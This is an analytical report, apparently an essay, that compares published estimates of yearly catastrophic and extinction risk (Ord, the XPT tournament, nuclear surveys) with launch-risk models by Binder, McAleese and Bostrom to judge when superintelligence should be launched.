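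The result changes when McAleese adds technologies that don't exist yet. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity, and 1 in 50 for other dangers from human activity. Together they come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese says that if these other risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing, building superintelligence sooner might reduce the total. People would face AI first and have its help with the other risks, instead of facing those risks without it and then facing AI as well.

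A short delay, though, should be judged by how much each total changes during the wait, not by the totals themselves. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.09% a year, while McAleese expects research to cut launch risk by one percentage point in the same year. On his numbers, a year of delay removes about eleven times as much risk as it adds (own arithmetic). He partly recognizes this, writing that another year of delay might still be beneficial, but that waiting hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise.

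Binder's launch risk falls each year by a proportion of what remains, while McAleese's falls by the same amount each year until it approaches zero. On McAleese's estimate, the background hazard needed to justify launching now is 0.01/(1 − q), where q is the launch risk. That is 2% a year when the launch risk is 50% and still about 1% a year when it is 5% (own arithmetic). If progress is that steady, no plausible reading of his 8% justifies hurrying until the research is nearly finished. However, he expects diminishing returns at some point, and he calls his guess of one percentage point a year very uncertain.

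New technologies also don't arrive at a steady rate. If a cheap way to engineer a deadly virus were going to appear in year ten and carried a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity, then waiting from year nine to year eleven to launch superintelligence would add more than three percentage points of risk. An average over the century wouldn't show that jump. Launching before the virus technology arrives would be better unless the two extra years of safety research lowered the launch risk by about as much. McAleese would prefer to delay dangerous technologies, including AI, and speed up protective ones. If governments managed that, they could postpone superintelligence without having to face the other dangerous inventions first, but he admits that the coordination may be difficult.

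## Published estimates of catastrophic risk per year

Nobody can measure the yearly chance that humanity ends, so researchers either infer how high it could be from how long humanity has survived, or ask well-informed people for estimates. The first method gives firm results for asteroids and volcanoes. For nuclear war and engineered viruses, only the second is of much use, and its estimates differ by a factor of more than fifty. Yearly rates in this section are this report's own calculations unless credited to a source.

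### Extinction from natural causes

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds the background extinction risk using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so the evidence that the risk is below that level is weaker. Based on the survival of the whole genus *Homo* for about two million years, the risk is likely below 1 in 870,000, or roughly 0.0001%, a year.

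Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival may just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this objection by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two even if this step is extremely slow. The survival record would be very misleading only if the step had to take close to 200,000 years and could hardly ever happen sooner, which they find implausible. The bounds also fit the fossil record of other mammals and the frequency of large asteroid impacts.

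Natural extinction is too rare to matter here. Even the weakest upper bound, 0.007% a year, is below every required hazard in the earlier table for launch risks from 1% to 20%.

The method covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes newer ones such as nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious bound.

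The same method rules out little when applied to the nuclear age. People have survived the 81 years since 1945, and a constant extinction hazard of 2.8% a year would have given them a one-in-ten chance of doing so. By the weaker standard, the record therefore rules out only hazards above 2.8%. Our survival so far doesn't refute someone who needs a hazard of 2.6% a year to justify a 20% launch risk, but they would still need a positive reason to believe that figure.

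### Ord's estimates, with one conversion in full

McAleese used the best-known list of such judgments, from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. That total includes the 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics mentioned earlier, as well as 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These are personal best guesses, and Ord asks readers to treat them as showing only the right order of magnitude, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

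To get a background hazard from Ord's total, we have to remove AI and then convert a century into a year:

1. The chance of escaping every catastrophe is 1 − 1/6 = 0.8333.
2. The chance of escaping an AI catastrophe is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.
3. If the causes are independent, the chance of escaping everything except AI is 0.8333/0.9 = 0.9259, so the non-AI risk is 7.4%.
4. The yearly hazard is −ln(1 − p)/T = −ln(0.9259)/100 = 0.00077, or about 0.08% a year.

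Ord's separate estimates add up to nearly 0.09% a year, and rounding explains the difference. So the usual figure of 0.1% is a fair reading of his estimates, if slightly high.

In Ord's estimate of 0.08% a year, nuclear war and climate change each contribute 0.001%, and engineered pandemics contribute 0.034%. More than half of the total comes from two catch-all categories, unforeseen dangers and other dangers from human activity. An accelerationist who quotes the total is relying mostly on his worry about technologies that people have yet to invent or even imagine.

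In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord declined to give new numbers, saying that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. He did say that climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions are well below the worst scenario and partly because climate scientists have narrowed their estimates of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. He said nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control.

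He saw changes in both directions on pandemic risk. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models may let more people learn how to make dangerous viruses.

### Experts and superforecasters

The other large collection of estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in a forecasting journal as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). The tournament's 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future) made forecasts alone, then in teams, and wrote out their reasons.

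The organisers paid participants partly for predicting each other's answers, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for a long time. They defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. They moved the questions about pathogens causing catastrophe or extinction to separate surveys and didn't ask for reasons, because discussing engineered viruses might have suggested harmful ideas.

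The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Apart from the total, each expert figure comes from specialists in that danger.

| Cause | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
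| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | – | 0.05% | – |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The totals are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI medians and most of the superforecasters' figures come from a summary by Hadshar, written with the institute.

Removing AI from the superforecasters' 1% leaves 0.62% over 78 years, or 0.008% a year, which agrees with the rough figure of 0.01%. But the non-AI dangers they were asked about by name add up to only 0.09% by 2100, or 0.0012% a year, about a seventh as much. They estimated the total separately, and medians don't have to add up, because the median forecaster on one question is often not the median forecaster on another. They may also have allowed for dangers that the organisers didn't list. Either way, most of the 0.008% has no named cause, as with Ord's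 estimate.

The experts' total without AI is 0.04% a year, while their named causes add up to 0.02%. For catastrophes, the named causes add up to more than the total without AI, at 0.16% a year compared with 0.12%. Differences of this size are a reason not to read much into the second digit of any of these figures.

The two groups disagree most about whether a disaster would kill everyone. Their estimates differ by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and by a factor of seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that they may disagree more about nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, than about the chance of war. Forecasters with low estimates pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people live on remote islands and in the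 Arctic. Others doubted the climate models, which nobody has been able to test.

Biorisk experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' estimate. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, notes that only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so a couple of people could have changed the 1% figure substantially.

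### The nuclear survey

A larger and later survey covers nuclear weapons. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or 0.26% and 0.05% per year over about twenty years. A talk on a follow-up article, Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), gives the same two medians.

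The superforecasters' 0.05% is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, at 4% by 2100, which is also 0.05% a year. An event that kills 10 million people must be at least as likely as one that kills 820 million, and is surely much more likely. Different people answered the two surveys, and small probabilities are hard to judge, but at least one of these figures must be inaccurate.

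Earlier surveys produced higher rates. In 2005, experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, which Williams and colleagues convert to 2.2% a year. The figure is high partly because a nuclear attack can kill far fewer than 10 million people. No attack occurred, as would be expected 80% of the time if the estimate was right. The Project for Study of the 21st Century's *PS21 survey experts see increased risk of nuclear war* (2015) reports a 6.8% chance of catastrophic nuclear war within twenty years, or 0.35% a year. Williams and colleagues list the same poll at 0.45% because they take 2030 as its end date. They describe the event as a war deadlier than the Second World War, which killed about 80 million people. The 2015 panel therefore gave a higher rate than the 2024 experts, even though it was asked about a larger disaster.

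The 2024 survey also suggests that policy could lower the background hazard before AI arrives. The median expert thought that six policies, including a secure crisis line among nuclear states and regular reviews to prevent accidental launches, would together halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Superforecasters expected a 42% reduction. Neither group was hopeful that governments would adopt these policies. Experts gave the crisis line a 15% chance of being set up, rising to 25% if somebody spent $500 million promoting it.

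### Which required hazards fall inside the range

The yearly rates so far, with AI removed, are these. They mean different things in different columns.

| Estimate | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, natural causes | below 0.007%, probably below 0.001% | – | – |
| Ord's book | – | 0.08% | – |
| Tournament superforecasters, total | 0.008% | – | 0.09% (over 10% killed) |
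| Tournament superforecasters, named causes | 0.001% | – | 0.08% (over 10% killed) |
| Tournament experts, total | 0.04% | – | 0.12% (over 10% killed) |
| Tournament experts, named causes | 0.02% | – | 0.16% (over 10% killed) |
| Nuclear survey, superforecasters | – | – | 0.05% (10 million killed) |
| Nuclear survey, experts | – | – | 0.26% (10 million killed) |

Only the first two columns can be compared with the hazards needed to justify an immediate launch, because only they count extinction or something equally final. The nuclear experts' 0.26% does not meet the 0.25% needed to justify a 20% launch risk when safety research is slow, even though the number is higher, because it is the chance of a catastrophe with 10 million deaths. That is about 0.12% of humanity, and humanity would recover.

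The published range for final catastrophes, excluding AI, therefore runs from about 0.001% to 0.08% a year. The required rates compare with it as follows:

| Launch risk today | Required if launch risk falls 10% a year | Within the range? | Required if it falls 1% a year | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | slightly above Ord | 0.01% | yes |
| 5% | 0.55% | no, 7 times Ord | 0.05% | yes, but only on Ord's estimate |
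| 10% | 1.2% | no, 15 times Ord | 0.11% | slightly above Ord |
| 20% | 2.6% | no, 34 times Ord | 0.25% | no, 3 times Ord |

Ord's estimates are only orders of magnitude, so the two entries slightly above his figure are too close to call. At the faster rate of safety progress, an argument from catastrophe alone clearly fails for any launch risk of 5% or more. At the slower rate, it can work for a launch risk of 5%, and perhaps 10%, for people who share Ord's view of the other dangers.

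Even this is too generous, because it allows the background hazard and the launch risk to come from different forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so it is fairer to take both numbers from the same source. Rearranging the earlier condition then shows how slow safety research would have to be. Launching now can beat waiting a little longer only if the safety progress rate r is below b(1 − q)/q, where b is the background hazard and q is the launch risk.

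| Whose estimates | Background hazard | Launch risk | Launching now needs launch risk to fall by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.077% a year | 10% | 0.7% a year |
| Experts | 0.040% a year | 6% | 0.6% a year |
| Superforecasters | 0.008% a year | 1% | 0.8% a year |

In the last two rows, the launch risk is the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. Hadshar gives these figures from a follow-up survey of 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts. They only approximate the risk of launching superintelligence, since such AI may fall short of it. Ord's 10% includes the possibility that nobody builds dangerous AI this century, so his risk given a launch must be higher, which would lower his figure in the last column.

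The three answers are close, even though the hazards behind them differ by a factor of ten. At 0.7% a year, halving the launch risk would take about a century. Anyone who accepts any of these sets of beliefs and still wants to launch now to avoid catastrophe must think that safety research will achieve almost nothing.

Combining estimates from different sets changes the answer a lot. With Ord's background hazard and the superforecasters' 1% launch risk, launching now can be right as long as launch risk falls by less than about 7% a year. It is coherent to be pessimistic about pandemics and technologies not yet invented but relaxed about AI, and the case for speed as a way to reduce catastrophic risk depends on holding both views. Anyone making that case needs to explain why AI, the most powerful of the new technologies, would be the exception to their pessimism.

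### How much to trust the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they predicted better than educated members of the public but no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and assuming that current trends continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

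This doesn't yet tell us whom to believe about extinction, because forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. If the more accurate forecasters had given lower estimates of that risk, we would have a reason to prefer 0.008% to 0.04%.

The participants' clearest mistake was underestimating progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants don't underestimate all technology, since they expected too much progress in hydrogen production and in capturing carbon from the air. But the superforecasters' very low estimate for engineered pathogens depends partly on how quickly biology becomes easier, and they may have misjudged that too, given how badly they misjudged AI.

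Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. One reader of the tournament report pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who are more used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody has shown how much weaker. As another sign of instability, Williams reports that both groups' estimates of extinction risk from natural pathogens fell about tenfold between the surveys before and after the tournament.

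The experts were not a random sample. According to comments on the institute's announcement, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and just over half of the experts dropped out before the end. People who already worry about the end of the world are more likely to spend months forecasting it, which probably raised the experts' estimates.

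These forecasts also differ slightly from what is required for the timing argument, which is the hazard people would face during a pause, if nobody launched superintelligence. Williams notes that participants gave all-things-considered estimates, which include their guesses about future policy. They would also have had to include the chance that advanced AI arrives before 2100 and changes the danger from everything else. Their figures are too low for this purpose if many forecasters assumed that AI would eventually make pandemics rarer, and too high if they assumed it would make pandemics more common.

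I would treat all of these rates as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. (This report's comparison survives a good part of that. A hazard ten times Ord's would justify launching now at a launch risk of 5%, with safety progress of 10% a year, but still not at 10%.)

### If the hazard is rising

The superforecasters expected the yearly risk to change over the century. Excluding AI, their medians imply an extinction hazard of about 0.001% a year until the end of 2030, 0.013% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.007% from 2051 to 2100. A single average for the century is therefore several times the rate they expected for the years immediately ahead, which are the years a short delay would add.

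In Binder's model, a rising hazard shortens the best wait but is not a reason to launch now, because the choice between launching today and waiting slightly longer depends on today's hazard. If that is below the required rate, waiting a little is still better, however dangerous the 2040s may be.

Suppose that launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, and that the background hazard starts at 0.01% a year. If the background hazard stays constant, the best launch date is about 51 years away. If it doubles every ten years, the best date is about 31 years away. This difference matters a lot to anyone considering a ban, but it doesn't affect whether a two-year pause is worthwhile.

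The effect on total existential risk also depends on which danger rises. Experts in the nuclear survey thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and expected it to double the risk. But tripling nuclear war's contribution to Ord's existential hazard would raise his total only from 0.077% to 0.079% a year.

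Engineered pandemics could raise the total much more. If their share of Ord's hazard rose tenfold, the total would be about 0.38% a year. With launch risk falling by 10% a year, the break-even launch risk would then be about 3.5%, up from 0.7%. This is the strongest catastrophe argument for speed, but it still wouldn't justify launching at a 5% risk. It also assumes that something other than AI causes the rise, since a pause might slow a rise caused by AI.

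### Expected deaths from disasters that people survive

Most of the catastrophes that forecasters consider likely would leave billions of people alive. They have little effect on a model that measures only extinction risk, but the deaths they would cause matter in an argument about lives lost. Multiplying the yearly chance of an event by the number of people it would kill gives an expected yearly toll, which can be compared with ordinary deaths.

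Teams in the tournament usually estimated that, historically, the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years was 0.1% to 0.5% a year, most often 0.3% to 0.35%. If such an event killed an average of 3% of today's 8.2 billion people, the most common estimates would mean about 800,000 expected deaths a year. Most forecasters thought that vaccines and better public health had lowered the risk from natural diseases below its historical level. The median superforecaster gave a 3.6% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of people by 2100, and a 4% chance that an engineered one would. Biorisk experts gave 8% and 10%.

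Combining these with the forecasts for events that kill over 10% of humanity gives a minimum, a middle and a maximum estimate. The minimum assumes that each pandemic in the lower category kills 1% of humanity and each one in the upper category kills 10%. The middle estimate assumes 3% and 25%, and the maximum assumes 10% and practically everyone. Nuclear wars that kill over 10% are treated like pandemics in the upper category. All three estimates exclude extinction.

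| Expected deaths a year | Minimum | Middle | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, superforecasters | 0.25 million | 0.7 million | 2.5 million |
| Pandemics, experts | 0.5 million | 1.2 million | 4.7 million |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.4 million | 1.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Nuclear war, experts | 0.8 million | 2.0 million | 8.2 million |
| Both, superforecasters | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 6.7 million |
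| Both, experts | 1.3 million | 3.3 million | 12.8 million |

Smaller disasters add modestly to expected deaths per year. Ord calls Covid the biggest pandemic in a hundred years and puts its death toll above 25 million. A pandemic that kills 25 million people adds an average of 250,000 deaths a year if it happens once a century, and a million if it happens every 25 years. Nuclear wars that kill between 10 million and 820 million people add about 75,000 deaths a year by the experts' estimates, assuming they kill 50 million on average.

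Ordinary causes kill about 62 million people a year. Superforecasters' middle estimates of deaths from pandemics and nuclear war add up to 3% of that number, and experts' estimates add up to 5%. Even the experts' maximum, which assumes that every large nuclear war kills nearly everyone, is about a fifth of the number from ordinary causes.

A yearly average like this is a strange way to describe nuclear war, because the number of such deaths is zero in almost every year, while a single war that killed a quarter of humanity would cause as many deaths as 33 ordinary years. Someone might reasonably care more about preventing that war than preventing the same number of deaths spread over decades, because a collapse of food supplies and governments would also ruin the survivors' lives. But Andreessen's argument counts lives, so deaths that come all at once get no extra weight in it. On the experts'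 middle figures, a technology that prevented one in nineteen ordinary deaths would save as many people as one that ended large pandemics and nuclear wars altogether.

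## Ordinary death as the cost of delay in Bostrom's model

When launch risk falls by 10% a year, the break-even risk is about 1% if only extinction counts, as in Binder's model, and nearly 19% if each person's own death counts. The higher figure follows from Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in which he asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well people now alive will live.

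This is a person-affecting view, on which the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Extinction is bad on this view because it kills about eight billion people who would otherwise have lived longer. The calculation leaves out people who would have been born later.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the disease might kill him first. Hunt and Yampolskiy, among others, have instead compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because someone who refuses to play Russian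 roulette stays safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence still die.

The comparison correctly reflects that waiting carries risks, but it exaggerates the urgency. The patient expects to live several more months, whereas the average person alive today has about 40 years left by Bostrom's estimate. A closer parallel would be a healthy person in their early thirties who is offered an operation that might kill them tonight or might let them live for more than a thousand years. Some people would accept, but most would first ask how quickly the surgeons are improving. A patient can also refuse surgery, and accepting it risks only his own life.

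### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model offers two choices: launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. With it, they live another 1,400 years unless the launch kills them. If x is the launch risk, launching gives the longer expected life when

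(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. Someone whose death rate stayed at about 0.07% a year would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). This would be the remaining life expectancy if medicine stopped ageing but people still died in accidents. Bostrom calls it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and because he leaves out more radical possibilities such as copying minds into computers.

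The tolerable risk depends heavily on how much life people gain. If a successful launch adds only 20 years, so that people live another 60 instead of 40, the tolerable risk falls to 33%. It is higher if the launch also makes life better. If life after the launch is k times as good as life now, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, the tolerable risk is 1 − m₁/(k × m₀). With life twice as good, that is 98.6% for the 1,400-year case and 66.7% for the 60-year case.

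Launch risk here means the chance of extinction or, more generally, the share of people the launch is expected to kill. Bostrom adds that people could tolerate an even higher chance that superintelligence is misaligned (has goals its makers didn't intend), because a misaligned system might not kill everyone.

The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it, so it is an argument only against a permanent ban. Very few people want superintelligence never to be launched. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to favor building it eventually. The figure is irrelevant to a pause of a few years, because people could still gain the 1,400 years after the pause, probably at a lower risk.

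### Choosing a launch date

The timing model adds this option. Before launch, everyone has a constant yearly chance of dying of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, which is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. After a successful launch it is m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. As in Binder's model, launch risk starts at q₀ and falls at rate r. If the launch happens in year t, a person can expect to live another

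E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − q₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive in year t by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

It helps to look at what one more year of waiting does when launch risk is q. A person gains a year of ordinary life. They also have a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and missing the 1,400 years, which costs 35 × (1 − q) expected years. In exchange, safety research makes the launch safer, which is worth 1,400 × r × q years. With launch risk falling by 10% a year (r = 0.105), the totals are (own arithmetic):

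- at a launch risk of 5%, 1 − 33.3 + 7.4, a loss of about 25 years of expected life for each year of waiting;
- at 20%, 1 − 28 + 29.5, a gain of about 2.5 years;
- at 50%, 1 − 17.5 + 73.8, a gain of about 57 years.

The gains and losses cancel when launch risk reaches the break-even risk,

q = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

which is 18.6% for these inputs. This is almost the same as Binder's b/(b + r). Bostrom has replaced a background hazard of 0.1% a year with a personal death rate of 2.5%, and he subtracts m₁ because people still sometimes die after a successful launch.

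Someone who starts from a launch risk of 5% is already below 18.6% and should launch at once. Someone who starts from 20% should wait about eight months, and someone who starts from 50% should wait a little over nine years. The table shows how much depends on getting the date right (own arithmetic from the formula for E(t), with launch risk falling by 10% a year):

| Launch after | Expected years left if launch risk today is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
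|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1,330 | 1,120 | 700 |
| 5 years | 1,204 | 1,094 | 875 |
| 10 years | 1,080 | 1,023 | 909 |
| 20 years | 860 | 844 | 813 |
| 40 years | 540 | 539 | 537 |
| never | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At a starting risk of 20%, the recommended eight-month delay raises expected life only from 1,120 years to 1,121, and waiting five years instead lowers it by only about 2%. The date matters much more to people who think the risk is much higher or lower. At a 50% risk, a person loses 23% of their expected life by launching today instead of on the best date. At 5%, they lose 19% by waiting ten years. After 40 years, the starting risk hardly matters because research has made the launch safe, but by then 63% of the people now alive have died.

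This supports the accelerationist claim more than the catastrophe argument did. At a launch risk of 5%, delay shortens life expectancy, assuming a rate of safety progress at which the catastrophe argument failed. But this falls well short of supporting Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration" costs lives, because at a launch risk of 50%, delay saves lives.

### Why very fast and very slow progress both favor an early launch

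In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, slower safety research requires a longer wait only up to a point. The break-even risks are our own calculations from the formula above.

| Launch risk falls each year by | Break-even risk | Best wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
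| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The best wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate. If research is very fast, people should insist on a much safer launch, but they don't have to wait long for it. If research is very slow, waiting achieves so little that it is better to accept the present risk, as in Binder's model. Assuming a constant rate of progress, the best wait for a starting risk of 50% is at most about 9.6 years, reached when launch risk falls by about 7.6% a year. The maximum is 3.3 years for a starting risk of 20% and about nine months for 5% (own arithmetic).

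At the most extreme starting risk that Bostrom considers, 99%, the best policy with no safety progress at all is never to launch. With progress of 0.1% a year, it is to wait 58 years. (One of his published waits is a misprint. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table has 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4, as a commenter on the web version worked out.)

The top rows are hard to accept. They imply that someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that research would cut this by only 1% a year, should launch today. Such a person is like a dying patient who knows that no better surgeon is coming. The reasoning is valid given the inputs, but it depends on a successful launch adding 1,400 years of life. If success adds only 20 years and launch risk falls by 10% a year, the break-even risk drops from 18.6% to 6.4%, and someone who starts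 from 20% should wait almost 11 years instead of eight months (own arithmetic). Bostrom uses the 20-year case only for the choice between launching now and never launching, and in all his timing tables he assumes that success ends ageing.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing everything

So far, every year of life has counted equally in the model, no matter when it comes. Bostrom changes this in steps, and each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. The waits, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assume that launch risk falls by 10% a year.

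| Version of the model | Best wait from 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

**Discounting** means giving benefits less weight because they come later. Bostrom's model already accounts for the chance of dying first, so the discount rate covers only pure impatience. At a rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after launch count as about 33, and the 40 years without it count as about 18. Launching then offers less than twice as much as not launching, instead of 35 times as much. Because there is less to gain, the tolerable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44% (own arithmetic).

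Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely causes very long delays unless the rate is quite high. That is true when launch risk falls by at least 10% a year. But if the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 14 years to 76. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, the same discount rate makes the best wait 612 years. For people now alive, waits that long amount to never launching. So if safety research is slow, the choice between hurrying and giving up superintelligence altogether can depend, oddly, on how impatient a person is.

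**A better life after launch** shortens the wait and can reverse the effect of impatience. With a 50% starting risk, if life after launch is no better than life now, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

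But a better life after launch can justify only so much haste. As its quality grows without bound, the break-even risk approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. With a 3% discount rate and launch risk falling by 10% a year, this limit is 34%. Someone who starts from a 50% risk should therefore still wait about three and a half years, however good life after launch would be (own arithmetic), because even a person who cares only about reaching paradise wants the best chance of getting there. I find this one of the more useful results, because people so often cite the wonders AI will bring as a reason to hurry.

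Few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom models this **diminishing value** of extra years with a standard formula from economics, in which x years of life are worth x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) and a higher γ means more reluctance to gamble. He takes γ = 0.26 as his central value, based on studies of how people value different lengths of life, and also tries 0.15 and 0.35. A differently shaped curve fitted to the same evidence gives broadly similar waits.

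This makes people only slightly more cautious. Leaving discounting aside, someone with γ = 0.26 refuses the coin flip but accepts the same gamble if the chance of doubling their remaining years is just above 60%. At γ = 0.35, they accept at about 64% (own arithmetic). Bostrom writes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture", but his settings don't really test substantial risk aversion. Even the most cautious one describes a person who would take about a 36% risk of dying today to double the years they have left, which is more risk than many people would accept.

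Even after the best wait, the launch remains dangerous. With all three changes and launch risk falling by 10% a year, someone who starts with a 50% risk launches when it reaches 20.6%, and someone who starts with a 99% risk launches at 21.6%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 20.6% launch risk means an expected 1.7 billion deaths (own arithmetic). Only much faster research brings the risk at launch down to a few percent. If the risk halves every year, people launch at about 4%.

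### Whose interests favor haste

Many people have far more or far fewer years left than the average of 40. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a break-even risk of 48% for somebody with 10 years left and 13% for somebody with 60. When the launch risk is 20%, the first person should want to launch today and the second should want to wait about four years (own arithmetic, which is rough because nobody's chance of dying stays constant for 60 years). People whose lives are bad also have less to lose. Bostrom therefore expects the best launch date to be earlier for people who are old, sick, poor or miserable than for people who are young and comfortable.

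Bostrom combines this with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. If society gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, it should launch earlier than the tables indicate. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is shorter.

The conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. Giving priority to people with few years left favors the old and an earlier launch, while giving it to people who have lived few years so far favors the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just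 because he has lived less so far. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which again favors an earlier launch, because he thinks that in rich countries people who are now around 80 have the shortest total lifespans, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress.

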